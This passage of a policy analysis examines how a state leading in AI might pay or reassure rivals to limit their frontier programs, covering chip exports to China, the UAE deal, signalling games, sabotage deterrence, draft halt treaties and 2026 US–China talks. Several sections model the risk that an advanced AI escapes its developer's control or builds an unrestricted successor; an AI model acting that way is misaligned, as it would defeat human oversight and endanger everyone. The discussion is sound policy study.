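The concession needed rises one for one with the power the builder expects to gain, and the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01. A government that believes frontier AI will decide who runs the world would therefore want most of what is in dispute, and small misjudgments would prevent a deal. An error of 10 percentage points in estimating AI's military importance changes the concession needed by 0.10, twice the width of the widest range in the table, and estimates differ by far more than 10 points.

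Ordinary benefits could hardly amount to a concession of 0.60 or more. The American programs that Dennis and colleagues describe include a $100 million partnership for developing countries and nearly $8 million in export financing for AI over almost four years. These programs were never meant for China, but they show how far current practice is from concessions on this scale.

Power-sharing could provide more of the amount needed to buy off the builder, and the leading state couldn't later reduce the builder's share by stopping payments. If the leading state gave the builder something that raised its chance of prevailing without frontier AI from 40 to 50 percent, the builder's ordinary share would rise to 0.40, which is the full amount needed in the first row. In the last row, however, the leading state would have to raise the builder's chance to 90 percent, giving away the lead it was trying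 to protect.

Detection is harder with China than with a middle power. China has large data centers for ordinary services, and the same chips can run an existing model or train a new one. The same difficulty kept the great powers from limiting aircraft between the world wars. Without good detection, the leading state would not know whether it was getting anything in return for its concessions.

The formula also leaves out what happens if China stops and the United States continues. China's ability to catch up would then weaken every year, and so would the threat that gives the United States a reason to keep making concessions.

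### How a shared fear of disaster changes the price

While a bomb mainly threatens its builder's enemies, many researchers fear that an advanced AI system could escape its developer's control and harm everyone, including the country that built it. A country that shares this fear may accept smaller concessions in return for limiting its program.

Suppose that if the rival builds, each later period brings a 1 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both states with nothing from then on. The smallest share the rival would accept for not building then falls from 0.40 to about 0.35, and the largest share the leading state would concede rises from 0.45 to about 0.49. If the chance is 2.4 percent or more, the rival accepts the ordinary share. But if the leading state's own project already creates the 1 percent risk whatever the rival does, holding back no longer makes the rival safer, so it would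 still require a share of about 0.39.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies when two states would each choose to suspend work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Each state either pauses, which is safe, or races, which is faster but carries a 15 percent chance of losing control if that state wins. C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. For evenly matched states in a fairly predictable, winner-takes-all race, the paper's formulas imply that each state will pause if the other does once C exceeds about 1.6, but will pause regardless of what the other does only once C exceeds about 8.9.

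Between those two values, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each has to trust the other to pause. A state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause, because racing is its best chance of overtaking. If it has a one-in-five chance of winning when both make the same choice, C must exceed about 3.1 before it will match a pause.

The model has no payments between states, but they are simple to add. The table gives the smallest payment that would persuade the trailing state to pause, as a fraction of the value of a safe win.

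| Cost of losing control (C) | Payment if the leader also pauses | Payment if the leader keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A rival that fears disaster needs almost no concessions to stop its program if the leader stops too, but that fear barely changes what it needs if the leader continues. A government that warns its rival about the dangers of superintelligence while building it as fast as it can should therefore not expect the warning to reduce the concessions much.

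The payments in the middle column also assume that the trailing state could race unnoticed while the leader paused. If the leader would notice in time and resume racing, then at C = 1 the trailing state could expect only 0.02 from racing and 0.20 from pausing. It would then need no payment to pause, so monitoring could be more useful here than money.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, citing open letters, American opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. These are fair evidence of Western opinion, but little evidence of how Chinese leaders weigh that danger against the danger of falling behind. The 15 percent figure is also Roussel and colleagues' interpretation of surveys in which experts disagreed widely.

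A second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), lets two firms respond to each other over time. Each firm can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

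The outcome depends on how the disaster rate from racing compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a slower pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, endless racing is unstable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of full speed (g = 0.9), the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, since keeping pace with it then means giving up little progress.

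Restraint is harder when firms reveal new systems only after a delay, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, cooperation fails if the delay is too long.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they leave out payments too. In their pacing strategy, the firm that is behind always advances at full speed until it catches up, and the leader sometimes waits for it. Shared fear can lead two equals to slow down together, but in this arrangement it does not lead the weaker one to stay behind. A leading state that wants to keep its lead would still have to pay its rival not to catch up.

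### Selling American chips to China

American chip sales to China are a partial test of whether access reduces a rival's own efforts. One argument for selling is that Chinese companies with good American chips will have less reason to switch to Chinese ones. China's chip industry would then grow more slowly, and the United States would keep a supply it could later cut off. The argument against selling is that Chinese companies would also use the chips to train AI.

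American policy on AI chip exports to China changed repeatedly in 2025. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted the exports in April and three months later let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to fit within American export limits. At the end of the year, it approved sales of a more powerful chip, the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

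In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The United States had by then licensed more Chinese buyers. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) describes continued scrutiny, however, in both Beijing and Washington. China admitted its first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, under import licenses granted case by case. Each company had American permission for perhaps 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

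Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in its third quarter. By November 17 it had stopped shipping them and was forecasting no more such sales, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.

China's own effort does not seem to have slowed. James found that Chinese-made chips already dominated the market when the H200s arrived. Alibaba alone has announced more than $53 billion of investment toward superintelligence, over twenty times what Nvidia earned from those sales in the quarter. By rationing imports, the Chinese government also appears to have protected its chipmakers from the dependence the sales were supposed to create.

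This is evidence against the dependence argument, but it is not decisive. The sales were small and came late, after years of American restrictions had already given China a strong reason to make its own chips. Steady sales from the beginning might have worked better. The United States also did not ask China to limit its AI development in exchange, so we can learn little from the sales about how China would respond to a conditional offer.

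### What the United Arab Emirates gave up

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a smaller state that did give something up for access. G42, its leading AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually have 5 gigawatts of power, as much as Belfield expected the largest training run of 2030 to need.

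The Emirates did not give up developing their own AI. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues listed them among the countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities, and Emirati institutions have continued to release models since. CNAS recommended that the United States continue such partnerships in the Gulf, with safeguards to keep its partners from overtaking it in computing power. Those safeguards would limit the Emirates' computing power but still allow them to develop their own AI.

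The United States therefore offered concessions to get the Emirates to distance themselves from China, which they could do quickly and American officials could verify by inspecting the equipment. The Emirates could credibly have turned to Chinese suppliers, and Washington valued their giving up that option more than a promise not to build a system that might never have reached the frontier.

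## Security guarantees from the state that leads in AI

A rival that accepts chips, money or access in return for holding back lets the leading state pull further ahead. If advanced AI proves as powerful as some people expect, the leader could later take back everything it had conceded. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. A rival that fears this needs a security guarantee as well as concessions.

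The running example shows how much the fear matters. Suppose the builder thinks that in every later period there is a probability h that the leader gains such an advantage and takes the whole prize, unless the builder has its own system by then. The price of restraint rises from 0.40 to

(0.40 + 3.6h)/(1 − h).

A leader that would never attack will concede at most 0.45, so the deal fails if the rival puts h above about 1.2 percent. If h is 5 percent, the rival would need a concession of about 0.61, and a peaceful leader would rather let it build than concede that much. But a leader that intends to take everything could concede 0.61 and still expect a total of about 5.8, compared with 5.5 if the rival builds. A very generous offer might therefore make the rival more suspicious.

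### Why the promise is hard to believe

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI made this easy. Patell and Guest call such a threat "trampling". They want to keep a frightened rival from starting a preventive war, and do not ask it to give up its own AI. A rival that did give up its AI would have even more reason to worry, because it would have no comparable system of its own.

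Patell and Guest argue that the United States would be reassuring an adversary for its own benefit, since a war with a near-equal would do the country enormous harm even if it won. This is their reply to Americans who might object to offering any reassurance. They point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some ability to win a nuclear war.

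Governments often try to make their promises believable through costly signals, which are actions that require enough sacrifice to reveal something about their intentions or change their incentives. A decisive advantage in AI would weaken these signals in two ways.

A penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a country that has become far richer and stronger. If AI made everything in dispute ten times more valuable, a penalty fixed at today's prices would deter only a tenth as much.

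The other problem is that intentions change. A peaceful government may lose an election, or its leaders may become more ambitious once domination looks possible. No leader has ever held this much power, so leaders' past behavior is a poor guide to how they would use it.

### A signalling game

Patell and Guest adapt a set of games from Fearon, who used them to study how states show that they are willing to fight. In the new version, the leading state tries to show that it is willing not to. The game has three steps:

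1. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but its rival does not. It accepts a penalty, m, that it will pay only if it later exploits its advantage.
2. The rival sees the penalty and either starts a preventive war or waits.
3. If the rival waits, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

In the main example, the deal leaves the leader with 6.0 and the rival with 4.0, and a war would cost the leader 2.0 and the rival 1.0. A leader that exploits its advantage takes the rival's entire 4.0. An aggressive government values that gain, and a restrained one doesn't. (The game ignores the delay before the advantage arrives.)

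At the last step, an aggressive leader gains 4.0 − m by exploiting its advantage, where m is the penalty for doing so, and nothing by holding back. It therefore holds back only if the penalty is at least 4.0. Both kinds of leader will accept a penalty that large at the start, because refusing it would bring on a war that lowers their payoff by 2.0. The rival never learns which kind of leader it faces, but it can safely wait because even an aggressive one would hold back.

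Suppose the leader makes a nonrecoverable payment at the start. A restrained leader would pay up to 2.0 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 6.0, because it would avoid the war and also get the chance to take 4.0 later. An aggressive leader would therefore also make any payment that a restrained leader would make, so the rival can't infer from the payment that the leader is restrained.

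The table compares the four kinds of cost that Patell and Guest consider.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | What would stop an aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it exploits its advantage | Loss of reputation after a public promise | A penalty of at least 4.0 |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever it does later | Money it can't recover | No amount |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No amount |
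| Reducible cost | At the start, but it recovers the money by holding back | A deposit with a third party | A deposit of at least 4.0 |

A loss of reputation is unlikely to be worth 4.0, or two-fifths of everything in dispute. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments could punish the United States only if it still needed something from them.

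A deposit does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish the leader later. But in Patell and Guest's version, the leader also loses the deposit if the rival attacks first, and few governments would agree to that.

Patell and Guest also allow for a restrained government turning aggressive after it sends its signal. The rival then waits only if the probability of this is at most one in four in this example, which is its cost of war divided by its loss from being trampled. They argue that this risk can undo a promise backed by a penalty. That seems too strong for their own game, since a penalty of 4.0 would also stop a newly aggressive government. The one-in-four limit matters if the penalty is too small, or if a later government wants domination more than expected.

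### How a rival's uncertainty helps

The game assumes that the leader will certainly gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest find that restraint is much easier to demonstrate if the rival is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain one, or whether it would use one to dominate others.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would use it against the rival. The overall risk is 32 percent, so a rival that tolerates at most 25 percent would attack. The United States could prevent the war by lowering the rival's estimate of the chance of use from 80 to 60 percent, which lowers the overall risk to 24 percent. If the rival were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United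 States would get it, the United States would have to lower that estimate to 25 percent.

The promise may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up eventually needs to feel safe only until then. The risk of retaliation also makes a rival more willing to wait. If its loss from war were 3.0 instead of 1.0, it would wait even if it saw a 75 percent chance of being trampled. A war with a nuclear power could easily be that damaging.

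Persuading a rival not to build its own AI is harder than persuading it not to attack. In the game, the rival holds off attacking as long as it expects to lose no more than a quarter of its share. The bargain at the start of this section fails when h reaches 1.2 percent per period, a risk that takes away only about a tenth of what the builder would otherwise expect. Modest reassurances may therefore prevent a war but leave the rival determined to build.

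### Taking away the option to attack

A leader could also try to make an attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them, even on government orders.

Nobody can yet make an AI system refuse reliably. A rival would also have to check the systems it knows about and be confident that there are no secret ones, which brings back the conflict between inspection and military secrecy. Even a harmless system could speed up research that someone else turns into a weapon. It could also help build a successor without the same limits, unless each system refused to build such a successor. But making an AI system's behavior permanent is dangerous, because developers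 might later need to correct a mistake.

Some weaker measures are available now:

- AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a system should behave.
- The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force.
- Congress could tighten its control over military and covert action.

The wording of such laws would matter because an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Some measures could also alarm the rival they are meant to reassure, which might take new rules for secret AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are coming.

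Patell and Guest think several of these measures together might be enough. In case they are not, the paper describes three more speculative mechanisms.

The United States could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it attacked. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack afterward. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips, because the United States could keep them in a foreign country indefinitely and still use them over the internet. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. The deposit would have to be large enough to matter to a much richer country, and the host would have to act before American forces could recover the chips.

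**Active shields** are weapons that work only in defense. Rivals would have to confirm that the weapons had this limit and that the United States had no large arsenal without it. The weapons would also need to detect an attack reliably, even if their owner faked one to unlock them or an enemy hid a real one to keep them locked. A simpler rule, such as disabling any missile that enters a certain country's airspace, would be easier to check.

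Under **automatic degradation**, an American first strike would trigger damage to important American assets, such as a power cut at military data centers. The mechanism requires a signal that no one can forge, because a false alarm could be disastrous. The closest precedent is the 2015 Iran deal, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

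Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today. Escrow looks the most practical of the three because it relies on existing technology, and the United States could begin with a small deposit. This would do little by itself, but it could help persuade a rival that is already close to deciding to wait.

### Protecting an ally that holds back

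A decisive advantage in AI could make a state's promises to allies easier to believe, even though it makes its promises to rivals harder to believe. Allies have doubted American nuclear guarantees partly because keeping them could lead to the destruction of American cities. Patell and Guest note that a state with a decisive advantage could make credible threats because it would face hardly any risk in a war. An ally might then be more willing to trust the leader's protection and give up its own frontier AI.

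However, the ally would be safe only as long as the leader remained friendly. AI could also make the ally's dependence harder to reverse than West Germany's was.

Promises to allies can also weaken promises to rivals. The Trump administration justified its 2025 strikes on Iran partly as helping another country defend itself, and Patell and Guest warn that a government could justify attacking a rival in the same way. Purely defensive weapons would be valuable because they could protect an ally without threatening its neighbors.

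The United States could keep a large part of its computing power in an allied country, for a similar purpose to its troops in South Korea. An attack on the ally would then damage American AI too. The ally would also gain some influence over its protector. Chips are easier to move than military bases and soldiers' families, though, and the ally would notice if the United States started removing them.

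### Threats of sabotage, or no superintelligence at all

Other writers would not rely on the leader's promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter one another by threatening sabotage. If one state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disrupt the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on its data centers. Patell and Guest quote a later article in which Hendrycks and Adam Khoja say that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that the article does not consider whether a state could earn that trust.

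Threatening sabotage has the advantage of not depending on the leader's good intentions. But the rival has to know how far the leader's project has progressed, and in Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programs, uncertainty about progress leads to mistaken attacks. Sabotage may also only delay the project, and the leader may treat a strike on its data centers as the start of a war. Threats and promises could work together, since a believable guarantee from the leader gives its rivals less reason to sabotage it.

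Corentin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that no state should build superintelligence. They think the usual argument for racing defeats itself, because if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, rivals have a strong reason to go to war to stop it. A hurried developer could also lose control of the system. If neither side builds it, the leader does not have to promise what it would do with a decisive advantage. But each side has to be sure that the other has stopped, and the side that is ahead gives up more.

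A third group doubts that the leader can gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest cite several such analyses, including one by the RAND Corporation, and take the objection seriously. The leader would have to limit the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could accept, and a few surviving nuclear weapons would be enough to prevent that. If the doubters are right, a nuclear-armed rival already has most of the protection it needs, and the leader's promises matter more to countries without nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest reply that a government may start a war over a threat it believes is real, even if it isn't.

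### What proposed agreements offer, and what happens to a state that leaves

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty for the kind of halt that Katzke and Futerman want. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Members would keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in monitored facilities.

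Members could keep using existing AI, and the coalition might offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure. Countries outside the treaty would not get AI chips. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology, but China's largest benefit would be that the United States stops too. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Neither power pays the other, which fits the earlier finding that a rival afraid of disaster needs little payment if the leader also pauses.

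A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the others could respond with "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The draft allows these only as a last resort, except in emergencies, and forbids using them to seize territory or change a regime.

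These terms would be believable against a small country, but enforcing them against the United States or China could mean war between nuclear powers. A government that wanted to leave might also prefer to cheat in secret, because it would lose its chips if it gave notice. The treaty's council must agree unanimously to a surprise inspection. Its only members at first are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other.

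Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which both countries install switches that let either one permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. This would work much like Patell and Guest's automatic degradation, except that a government would decide whether to shut the chips down. The switches would make leaving the deal almost pointless, but each country would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated dispute.

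Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end. The paper surveys earlier weapons and environmental treaties and finds that none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Most deal with a state that wants to leave early.

Finke recommends a five-year limit on the computing power used to train AI. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

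| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed members | The United States and China first, then as many others as possible | NATO members and China |
| What a state gets for holding back | The same limits on its rivals, existing AI and possibly security | The same limits on its rivals and a say in relaxing them |
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
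| What a state loses by leaving | Its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Mainly its reputation |

Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because the fastest frontier data center took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. But the short notice would also help a member that simply wanted to race. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, so an American withdrawal could leave China little time to respond.

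Like the temporary deal in the main example, a five-year limit could end early unless both sides expected to renew it. Finke acknowledges that AI developers could spend the last years preparing to expand. Past treaties also suggest that damage to a state's reputation is a weak penalty for leaving. The United States has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice, and Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, before the treaty expired.

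Neither plan requires the leader to promise restraint if it gains a decisive advantage, because both are designed to prevent anyone from gaining one. If the agreement collapsed, the weaker state would most need the kind of guarantee that Patell and Guest describe, but it would not have one.

### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

The US and China began government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for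 the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. After President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments reached no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*.

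Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent said in November that the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

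This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It could reduce the risk of accidental war, but it offers little protection against a deliberate attack, because a president who wanted to use a decisive advantage could approve the attack personally. In Patell and Guest's terms, it is a public promise with a small penalty for breaking it. They still see value in regular diplomacy, which can show whether a government's aims are changing and provide a place to negotiate stronger commitments.

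None of these agreements trades a concession for restraint in building AI. Both countries made the same promises about communication and military use, and neither agreed to slow its AI development. Meanwhile, American policy was moving away from concessions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's view that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

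Brookings lists chip controls and China's access to American models among the issues the dialogue still has to address. Looser chip controls and more access to models are the concessions the United States could most easily offer. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
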